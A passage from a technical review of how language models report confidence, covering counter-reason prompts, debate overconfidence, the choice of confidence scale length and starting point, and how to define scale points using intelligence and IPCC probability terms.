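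In the main analysis, no prompt improved accuracy significantly after correction for multiple tests, and two made it significantly worse. In a simpler secondary analysis, three prompts improved accuracy slightly. Two of them ask how often similar events happen, and the third asks for a general principle to guide the forecast. The pre-mortem also seemed to help in that analysis, but its effect wasn't significant after the correction. In a second study, which also included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combining the pre-mortem with other imagined scenarios didn't help either.

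This is a weaker test of counter-reasons than it may seem. The pre-mortem prompt tells the model to imagine that the event happened and explain why, then to imagine that it didn't happen and explain why. That resembles the condition in which Koriat and colleagues had people write one reason for their answer and one against it, which barely improved their calibration. The plain forecasts were also close to 50 on average, so there was little overconfidence for the prompts to reduce. The pre-mortem moved them slightly further from 50. Still, the results give no reason to expect a pre-mortem to improve a model's probabilities when the model has nothing to check the imagined failure against.

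### When the objections come from an opponent

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), models grew more confident as they debated an opponent, even though an opponent may raise tougher objections than a model would write for itself. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its three speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so these ratings should average 50. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the last, and in 61.7 percent of the debates both sides' final ratings were at least 75.

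Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, their confidence rose from 50.0 to 57.1. The format may be partly responsible, because each model gave its score right after writing another speech for its own side. It had read the opponent's earlier arguments, but it had also just produced new reasons supporting its own side.

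Prasad and Nguyen then told the models to consider explicitly both why they would win and why their opponent could win. With this prompt, confidence rose only from 67.0 to 70.1. It was still about 20 points too high on average, so the prompt limited the increase but did not correct the initial overconfidence.

The experiment can't show whether the prompt affected losers more than winners, because Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable way to tell them apart. Their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Models in a debate also have to defend a side, as did the lawyers who stayed just as confident after listing reasons they might fail. Objections may lower a model's confidence more when it reviews an answer it doesn't have to defend.

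### Invented and trivial objections

The value of an objection depends on how often the model makes similar objections to right answers. Suppose it reports a fault in a share $r$ of right answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right after the model reports a fault are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fault})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{r}{w}$$

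If 70 percent of the answers are right and the model objects to 80 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones, an objection should lower confidence only from 70 to 67 percent. A model that drops to 50 percent whenever it finds an objection would be badly underconfident on 83 percent of its answers. If the model instead reports only faults it can point to, and finds them in 10 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, finding a fault should lower confidence to 28 percent and finding none should raise it to 84 percent.

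Kaddour and colleagues didn't report how many of the bugs their reviewers found were real. Passing patches scored 5 to 11 points lower on average, so either false and irrelevant objections or the prompt's negative wording lowered the scores of good patches too. Trivial objections can also do harm because they are too easy to dismiss. In one case, the bug-finding reviewer mentioned minor concerns, decided they didn't affect the main use, and gave a failing patch a score of 85.

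A model may also miss the real fault in its answer because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77 percent of 105 programming problems on its first attempt, and the same share after criticizing and revising its own code. The paper attributes this to the critic and the author being the same model and making the same mistakes.

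A second model might find errors that the first one missed. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 check each other's answers to 10,112 questions about cause and effect and discuss any disagreements. They told the second model to look carefully for flaws but didn't require it to find one. Accuracy rose from 84.2 to 89.4 percent for Qwen3 and from 78.0 to 87.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. But a different reviewer won't necessarily give better confidence scores, even if it improves the answers. When Kaddour and colleagues had Gemini review 25 of GPT's patches with the plain prompt, it gave them an average score of 91, even higher than the 72 it gave its own.

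Using the counter-reasons to revise the answer is also risky. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), agents that looked for unstated requirements and then reviewed and repaired their own patches got better at anticipating problems but completed fewer tasks. When deciding which answers to escalate, it is safer to keep the original answer and use the counter-reason only for the score.

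Even a sound objection may not affect the score as a reader would expect. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that expressions such as "maybe" and "option" in a model's reasoning were associated with higher confidence, although they sound doubtful. Suppressing the phrases linked to confidence changed the scores, so the wording itself had an effect.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why a prompt might change confidence without making it more informative. The study found that models represent the likely accuracy of an answer and their stated confidence along two nearly perpendicular internal directions (cosine similarity below 0.04). Pushing a model along the confidence direction raised or lowered its stated confidence. A counter-reason prompt that acts mainly along this direction would produce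 a uniform shift like the one in GPT-5.2-Codex, but it is only a hypothesis that the prompt works this way.

Objections can be more informative if the model is told to name a specific fault that a person could check, such as a wrong date, a missing condition or an input that breaks the code. The prompt should also let the model reply that it found no such fault. A model that has to object every time will object to every answer, right or wrong, so $r$ and $w$ will be equal and the objection will provide no evidence about whether the answer is right.

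## How many points should the scale have, and where should it start?

Most prompts that ask for a confidence number use a scale from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, largely out of habit. A shorter scale is easy to try and might keep a model from defaulting to the same number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested this most directly. They had six models answer 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,319 GSM8K arithmetic problems and 817 TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions, and give their confidence on 13 different scales. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two from the Llama 4 family and two from the Qwen3 family.

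The prompt asked for a whole number after the answer. The lowest point always meant "no confidence at all" and the highest "absolute certainty", so only the numbers changed. To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted a score $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into a fraction:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}$$

A 15 on a scale from 0 to 20 therefore counts as 0.75.

### A few favourite numbers

On the ordinary scale from 0 to 100, the models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 values, and their three most common scores made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of replies.

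| Model | Most common score | Replies with that score | Share of those right | Three most common scores | Values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

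Roughly 90 percent or more of the scores were multiples of five. Dai and Wang suspect that models prefer these numbers because they are common in training text. In two of the open models, multiples of five accounted for 92 to 94 percent of the probability among the leading candidate tokens when the model was about to write its score. This measures the strength of the preference but doesn't explain its cause. Generating replies with more randomness weakened the preference only slightly.

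Small models can be even worse. Cacioli (2026) tested seven of them on trivia questions in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. On average, 91.7 percent of their confidence scores were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a score below 50 in more than 500 questions.

Clustered scores leave few usable thresholds for escalation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right 78 percent of the time overall. A rule to check every answer scored below 100 sends the reviewer about 32 of every 100 answers, and the next stricter rule sends all 100. Those 32 answers contain about 8 of the 22 errors, compared with 7 in 32 answers picked at random. The other 14 or so errors have a score of 100, so the reviewer doesn't see them.

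*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) supports this with another test of the same model. Discarding Gemini 3.1 Pro's less confident answers did not make the remaining ones noticeably more accurate, whereas keeping only the most confident 30 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers raised accuracy from 92.7 to 98.7 percent. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which tested models that grade students' work, ties also limited a smaller Gemini model. It used only three distinct confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.857 for Claude Haiku.

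*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a formal upper limit of $\kappa/n$ on the loss from ties, where $\kappa$ is the size of the largest group of tied answers and $n$ is the number of answers. The limit is low when no score is common, but for Gemini it is 0.684, which is too high to rule out much.

Clustering also makes ECE unstable, because moving one band boundary can split or merge a large share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a score of 90, of which 48 are right, and another 50 a score of 100, of which 45 are right. With ten bands, all 100 answers fall into the top band. Average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.93, so ECE is 0.02. With twenty bands, the two groups fall into separate bands. The model is underconfident by 0.06 on the first group and overconfident by 0.10 on the second, so ECE for the same answers is 0.08.

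Dai and Wang's figures show this effect. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten bands and 0.102 with twenty, a rise of 24 percent (they report about 13 percent in their text). When they used bands that held equal numbers of answers instead of bands of equal width, the ECE was 0.051.

### Meta-d′ and the efficiency ratio

Because ECE is unreliable for such scores, Dai and Wang relied mainly on meta-d′, a measure from psychology. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), which describes how well someone tells two things apart. Suppose a person has to say whether a faint light appeared on the left or the right. Let $H$ be the share of "left" answers when it was on the left, and $F$ the share of "left" answers when it was on the right. Then

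$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Someone who says "left" 84 percent of the time when left is correct and 16 percent of the time when it is wrong has a d′ of about 2.

Meta-d′ describes the person's confidence instead of their choices. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as this person's do. The efficiency ratio compares the two:

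$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the choices, and a ratio of 0 means they reflect none of it.

Dai and Wang use a simpler calculation. They choose a cut-off $t$ and find the share of right answers with a score above it, $H_2$, and the share of wrong answers with a score above it, $F_2$:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H_2) - \Phi^{-1}(F_2)$$

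If 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones get confidence scores above 90, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. The paper gives two cut-offs, 0.9 and 0.95, but its tables don't show which one was used.

The ratio's weak point is its denominator, d′, which Dai and Wang also calculate from the confidence scores, using the same formula at another cut-off. If 95 percent of right answers and 55 percent of wrong ones score above 80 in the same example, d′ is 1.52 and the ratio is 0.90, but both numbers come from the same confidence scores rather than from the model's choice of answers.

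Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* why such a ratio doesn't measure efficiency. Calculating d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions don't offer. If both figures come from one table of correctness and confidence, the ratio tends towards 1 regardless of the model's knowledge, and departures from 1 mostly reflect the shape of the score distribution. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper but dropped it for this reason. Dai and Wang's meta-d′ is still informative as a measure of discrimination at one cut-off.

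### From 6 points to 101

Dai and Wang added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, when they compared scale lengths. The table shows each model's efficiency ratio, with the average meta-d′ in the last row.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
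| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Average ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Average meta-d′ | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

The 0 to 20 scale performed best for every model, and the 0 to 5 scale performed worst. Each model's improvement over the 0 to 100 scale was statistically significant. The confidence intervals for the two average ratios overlap slightly (0.78 to 0.86 and 0.72 to 0.80), but that doesn't rule out a real difference, because the models answered the same questions each time. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales.

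The improvement is small. If scores followed the bell curves that meta-d′ assumes, AUROC would be $\Phi(\text{meta-}d'/\sqrt{2})$, and the average gain would raise it from about 0.857 to 0.870. GPT-5.2's would rise from about 0.90 to 0.91. Some of the larger gains in the ratio are also misleading. Llama 4 Scout's ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.83, but mostly because d′, the denominator, fell. Its meta-d′ only rose from 1.52 to 1.55.

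The 21 points from 0 to 20 correspond exactly to the multiples of five from 0 to 100, which models already use for nearly all their scores. The shorter scale therefore removes only values that models seldom write, so any gain has to come from models choosing differently among the values that remain. There is some sign of this in GPT-5.2's scores on the MMLU questions. On the 0 to 100 scale, 94.2 percent of them were multiples of five. On the 0 to 20 scale, 61.3 percent were (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20), so the model used the numbers in between more often. But 61.3 percent is still far above the 24 percent that equal use of all 21 points would give.

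### Raised floors and odd ranges

Some confidence scales for people don't start at 0, such as the one Koriat and colleagues used, which started at 50 because a guess between two options is right half the time. Dai and Wang tried floors of 20, 40 and 60, each labeled "no confidence at all". They also tried ranges that models have probably rarely seen, such as 3 to 38. The figures are again efficiency ratios.

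| Model | 0–100 | 20–100 | 40–100 | 60–100 | 0–97 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
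| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

A floor of 20 made little difference, but a floor of 60 made every model much worse. Part of that drop could come from converting the ratings to fractions. On a scale from 60 to 100, a 95 counts as 0.875, which is below both cut-offs. If a model gave the same numbers as before, it would rank its answers exactly as well, but its meta-d′ would change.

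The conversion can't explain everything, because the scores also bunched up. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's scores covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale, but only about 3 points (7.2 percent of the 40-point range) when the scale started at 60. Its ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. Raising the floor removes the low scores without making models spread their answers over the rest of the scale, so it makes the clustering worse.

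The range from 3 to 38 caused the most trouble. Between 8.6 and 21.2 percent of replies were clearly outside it, which Dai and Wang defined as more than 5 percent of its width beyond either end. Only 7 of its 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet these made up 58 to 68 percent of the scores. Three wider ranges (0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79) gave nearly identical results, all worse than those from 0 to 100.

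Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 made every model's result 0.02 worse. Dai and Wang conclude that 100 is an especially strong anchor for models. A simpler explanation may be that the new scale moves some scores past the cut-offs. A score of 90 counts as 0.90 on the old scale but 0.93 on the new one, which puts it above the lower cut-off, and a 95 moves above the higher cut-off in the same way. Since 90 and 95 are the most common scores for four of the six models, this alone could change the result.

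### The case for 0 to 20

The fixed cut-off is a problem for the main result too. Above 0.9, a scale from 0 to 10 has only one value, a scale from 0 to 20 has two, and a scale from 0 to 100 has ten. The boundary between high and low confidence therefore falls in a different place on each scale, and a scale may get the best result because its boundary happens to suit the numbers the models give most often. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the scale from 0 to 100.

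They do report that the shorter scale lowered ECE by 0.02 to 0.04 for the six main models. Most of this drop seems to depend on how the confidence scores were divided into bands. With ten bands of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.082. With bands that held equal numbers of answers, both models' ECE fell by only 0.003.

Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini's reported AUROC on the 0 to 100 scale is 0.79, but so many right and wrong answers were tied at 100 that it could not exceed about 0.64 on any of the three sets of questions, even if the remaining scores separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. GPT-5.2's reported accuracy on GSM8K is only 78 percent, although Xiong and colleagues measured 93.6 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. If the marking counted correct solutions as wrong, every measure of confidence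 on those problems would be off. Neither discrepancy shows that the shorter scale is no better, but these figures are not dependable enough to establish a difference of 0.03 to 0.08 in a ratio.

The MMLU and TruthfulQA prompts told the model to reply with only an answer and a score, without first reasoning as many current systems do. The GSM8K prompt asked for a worked solution, and the gain there was about the same as elsewhere (0.03 for GPT-5.2, for example). No prompt asked the model to reason about its confidence, so the scale might matter less, or more, when a model has first written a counter-reason. All three question sets have short, easily marked answers, so the result may not carry over to summaries, advice or long pieces of code.

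The gain persisted when the randomness of the replies or the wording of the prompt changed. On MMLU, it was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick at all three levels of randomness tested. It was also 0.03 for GPT-5.2 when the prompt told the model to act as a calibrated forecaster, and when the prompt reversed the labels so that the lowest number meant certainty. But these checks use the same ratio and cut-offs, so they can't detect a fault in the measure.

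No direct replication seems to exist yet, and results from related tasks differ on which scale is best. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve people rate the same 150 items, such as the quality of a summary, on three scales. The models' ratings agreed most with people's on the 0 to 5 scale, which did worst for Dai and Wang, and least on the 0 to 10 scale. But raters could use fractions, so the study tested the range of the scale rather than the number of points.

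*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) varied the number of points on scales that five recent models used to rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. For political leaning, agreement with the reference labels was highest with 3 points (0.58, where 1 is perfect) and lowest with 21 (0.48), although those labels described the news outlet, not the sentence. For sentiment, agreement was lowest with 3 points. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026), a study of translation, found that two older models had a lower ECE with six levels than with a number from 0 to 1, but the six levels were phrases, so the wording changed along with the number of points. In a comparison of prompts in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), a scale of 0 to 100 gave better calibration than one of 0 to 1.

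Research on people gives no clear number either. Dai and Wang cite work that puts the best number of response options at five to seven, and they attribute the higher number for models to the fact that models don't expend effort or tire. Jo and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. In some studies, more points made ratings more consistent, while in others very fine scales made them less consistent. Much of this research concerns attitudes and impressions, which have no right or wrong answers, so it is a weak guide to a scale meant to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

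The evidence on where the scale should start is more consistent. In one experiment, people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, apparently because they took negative numbers to mean the opposite of the quality and not just its absence. Jo and colleagues found a similar effect in models, which placed about half of the online comments in the most toxic third of scales with negative numbers, compared with 12 to 22 percent on scales without them (both figures are for scales that allowed decimals). The models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint. Confidence, like toxicity, runs from none to a great deal, so its scale should start at 0.

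A 0 to 20 scale is a reasonable option to test but hardly a reason to change a system that works. A team would struggle to confirm such a small gain on its own data. With 1,000 marked answers, 200 of them wrong, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.86 is already more than 0.01, about the size of the expected improvement. The 0 to 100 scale is also easier for people to read, because they can take an 85 as a percentage but have to convert a 17. Whichever scale a team chooses, it should count how many answers share each score before setting a threshold. It should also check that accuracy hasn't dropped, because a new response format can disrupt the answers. When Cacioli replaced the 0 to 100 scale with ten labeled classes, accuracy fell below 5 percent in five of the seven small models.

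## Does it help to say what each point on the scale means?

Dai and Wang compared scales that were defined only at the two ends, so their results don't show whether defining the points in between helps. Defining what a 60 or an 80 means might change how the model scores its answers, and it also shows the reader how to interpret the number.

### Frequency, evidence and action

A definition can describe how often such answers are right, how strong the evidence is, or what someone can safely do with the answer.

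| Kind of definition | Sample wording for 80 | Sample wording for 60 | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | "8 in 10 answers like this are right" | "6 in 10 answers like this are right" | Its success rate on similar questions |
| Evidence | "The source states it directly" | "The source implies it, given one assumption" | How well a source supports the answer |
| Action | "Safe to act on without review" | "Check one detail before acting" | Whether the risk of an error is acceptable |

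The frequency wording is the definition of calibration in plain words, so anyone with marked answers can check it. It is harder for a model to apply, because a model normally has no record of how its earlier answers turned out. "Like this" could also mean answers on the same topic, of the same difficulty or in the same format, and each of these groups has a different success rate.

With the evidence wording, the model can base its rating on the source, if the source is in the prompt, and a reviewer can check the same passage. But the rating doesn't give the probability that the answer is right, because the source may be out of date or the model may have misread it. Suppose a company grades 200 answers rated "the source states it directly" and finds that 184 are right. The label then corresponds to 92 percent accuracy, but only for that model and those documents. If the sources were old forum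 posts, the same label might correspond to 70 percent.

"Safe to act on" depends on both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right may be good enough for choosing a restaurant but not for setting a drug dose. If an error would do more harm, the score should fall even though the answer is just as likely to be right. An 80 on an evidence or action scale is a category label, not a probability, until someone has checked how often answers with that score are right.

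American intelligence analysts state how likely an event is and, separately, how much confidence their evidence gives them in that judgment. In invented examples from the US National Intelligence University (NIU), an analyst can plausibly have moderate confidence in the judgment that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but it makes no sense to write "almost certainly" and then report low confidence. Weak evidence rules out an extreme probability, but it doesn't determine which moderate probability is right.

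Defining the points on the scale in terms of evidence might still help the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Xia and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence depends mainly on the question and changes little when the answer changes. A definition that has the model check the source could tie the score more closely to the particular answer, but this is a hypothesis.

### Kent's words, ICD 203 and the IPCC

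People had trouble with undefined points long before language models. In March 1951, a CIA office called it a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65 percent. When he asked the members of the board that dealt with such estimates, their figures ran from 20 to 80 percent, according to an account that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is "likely"?*

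In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) argued for using a few key expressions consistently. He defined "almost certain" as about 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" as about 75 percent, give or take 12. His attempt to put numbers on such judgments did not prevail at the time. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

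US intelligence now has an official list of terms for likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is better known as ICD 203, prescribes seven terms with a percentage range for each. It also allows a second set of terms, such as "remote" and "probable", but strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar list with different ranges.

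| ICD 203 term | Range | Closest IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

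Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely", but climate scientists don't. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". If a prompt uses "likely" without giving a range, it is unclear which meaning applies.

Readers may not follow a published definition. In experiments with sentences from IPCC reports, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people read the probability terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended. Their readings came closer to the official ranges when the numbers appeared next to the words. Likewise, a definition that only the model sees can't help a reviewer, who needs it next to the model's score.

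### How models read the same words

Models already interpret these words roughly correctly. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, ten times each. They compared the results with human averages from an older review of 20 studies.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other words somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagree among themselves about this word. Some place it near 0 and others near 50, so it is a poor label for any point on a scale.

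The values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, whereas exact opposites would add up to 100. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" in the usual human sense will therefore tend to underestimate the probability it stands for.

Asking for a short explanation along with the number made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and, in a separate request, turn the phrase back into a number. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance, so a phrase can't reliably convey a probability for those models.

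The prompts in this study defined 0, 50 and 100 and added that a higher number always means more likely. The researchers included this because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. It is therefore worth labeling the two ends and the middle, if only to prevent that mistake.

A model can understand what a confidence term means and still misapply it to its own answers. For example, it can take "almost certain" to mean 95 percent but use it for answers that are right 70 percent of the time.

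### Giving each phrase a value from observed accuracy

Wang and Zhang describe several ways to turn a phrase into a number: taking values from surveys of people, fitting a value to each phrase using graded answers, or having a model read the phrase in context and assign a number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes people's readings from a meta-analysis of 35 common expressions. This makes each phrase mean what readers expect, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are right as often as the phrase implies.

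In 2023, Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 state their confidence by choosing from a fixed list of phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They compared two ways of assigning a number to each phrase. One used a social media survey with 123 respondents. The other used how often answers with that phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. The table shows the preprint's results for both methods and for having the models give a number from 0 to 1 instead.

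| Model and questions | ECE, number | ECE, phrase with survey value | ECE, phrase with observed accuracy | Accuracy of the more confident half, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.243 | 0.163 | 0.066 | 0.779, 0.712, 0.703 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.383 | 0.309 | 0.179 | 0.538, 0.469, 0.440 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.211 | 0.149 | 0.040 | 0.867, 0.860, 0.854 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.345 | 0.234 | 0.121 | 0.647, 0.642, 0.628 |

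On SciQ, the observed values cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.066 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.149 to 0.040 for GPT-4. This is recalibration with one value per phrase. It doesn't change the model's replies, so it isn't evidence that a better definition in the prompt would have changed them.

The more confident half of the answers became slightly less accurate in all four rows, so the new values must have changed the order of some answers. This can happen because the fitted values don't have to follow the order of the phrases. The rule kept the survey value only for phrases that never appeared among the marked answers, so a phrase that appeared once could get a value of 0 or 100. Requiring a minimum number of answers per phrase, or forcing the values to rise with the phrases, would avoid most of this.

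The same procedure works for evidence and action labels. The probability for "The source states it directly", like the one for "highly likely", is the share of answers with that label that are right.

Without such a count, the percentages assigned to the phrases can affect the result as much as the model does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues treated "very high" as 100 percent, while Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, treated it as 90. If a model's "very high" answers are right 85 percent of the time, it looks overconfident by 15 points under the first convention and by 5 under the second. A comparison of phrases with percentages therefore partly tests the conversion from phrases to numbers. This applies to the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which phrases had a lower ECE for five of the six open models.

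### Phrases with and without a range

The closest thing to a direct test is a robustness check in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Their main prompt offered ten confidence classes, each with a phrase and a range, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". They repeated the experiment with the phrases alone, and again asking the models for only a probability, such as 0.95. They tested open models with about 32 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder NonambigQA.

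The table gives averages calculated from their results for four models without extended reasoning and three reasoning models.

| Models and questions | ECE: phrase | ECE: phrase and range | ECE: number | AUROC: phrase | AUROC: phrase and range | AUROC: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning, TriviaQA | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.175 | 0.726 | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| No extended reasoning, NonambigQA | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.677 | 0.664 | 0.670 |
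| Reasoning, TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.132 | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.826 |
| Reasoning, NonambigQA | 0.221 | 0.231 | 0.339 | 0.741 | 0.738 | 0.783 |

Adding a range to the phrase made ECE worse for all four models without extended reasoning, on both sets of questions. For the reasoning models, it improved ECE in five of six comparisons. The exception was GLM-Z1 on NonambigQA, where ECE rose from 0.143 to 0.209, enough to make the average worse. The range may have hurt calibration because many readers take "almost certain" to mean more than 90 percent, so a range that starts at 90 makes the phrase fit more answers. Reasoning models may apply the range more carefully, but the experiment doesn't establish either explanation.

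Ranges had little effect on discrimination. AUROC rose in 5 of the 14 comparisons, fell in 8 and stayed the same in one, and no change was larger than about 0.04. When Yoon and colleagues resampled the questions for two of the models, the standard deviation of AUROC was about 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on NonambigQA, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Asking for a bare number gave the worst ECE in most comparisons, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that it is a poor way to ask. But for each of the three reasoning models, it gave the best AUROC on both sets of questions, probably because a number can separate answers that ten classes would leave tied. Someone who has answers already marked right or wrong could therefore do better by asking for numbers and using those answers to fit a calibration curve. Without marked answers, phrases would give more usable scores.

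This still doesn't test defined points against undefined ones, because "highly likely" has a meaning even without a range attached, and the version with bare numbers had neither the phrases nor the ten classes.

### Labelled classes and the top of the scale

Defined classes don't necessarily make a model use the whole scale. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) interrupted Qwen3-32B shortly before it finished reasoning about problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and asked it to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). It typically chose one of the top two, "Highly likely" or "Almost certain". When they asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, it typically answered 98 or 99.

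The high classes may have been justified, because Olmo-3-7B-Think, a much smaller model, solved 95 percent of the same problems in another part of the study. But the researchers didn't measure how well Qwen's classes matched its accuracy.

The researchers also showed Qwen the same reasoning after about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text from Shakespeare. The share of problems rated "Almost certain" rose from 62.0 to 90.4 percent. The partial solutions were identical, so the label "0.9–1.0" did not mean the same thing in both contexts. Values fitted to each phrase in short prompts may therefore be wrong in long ones.

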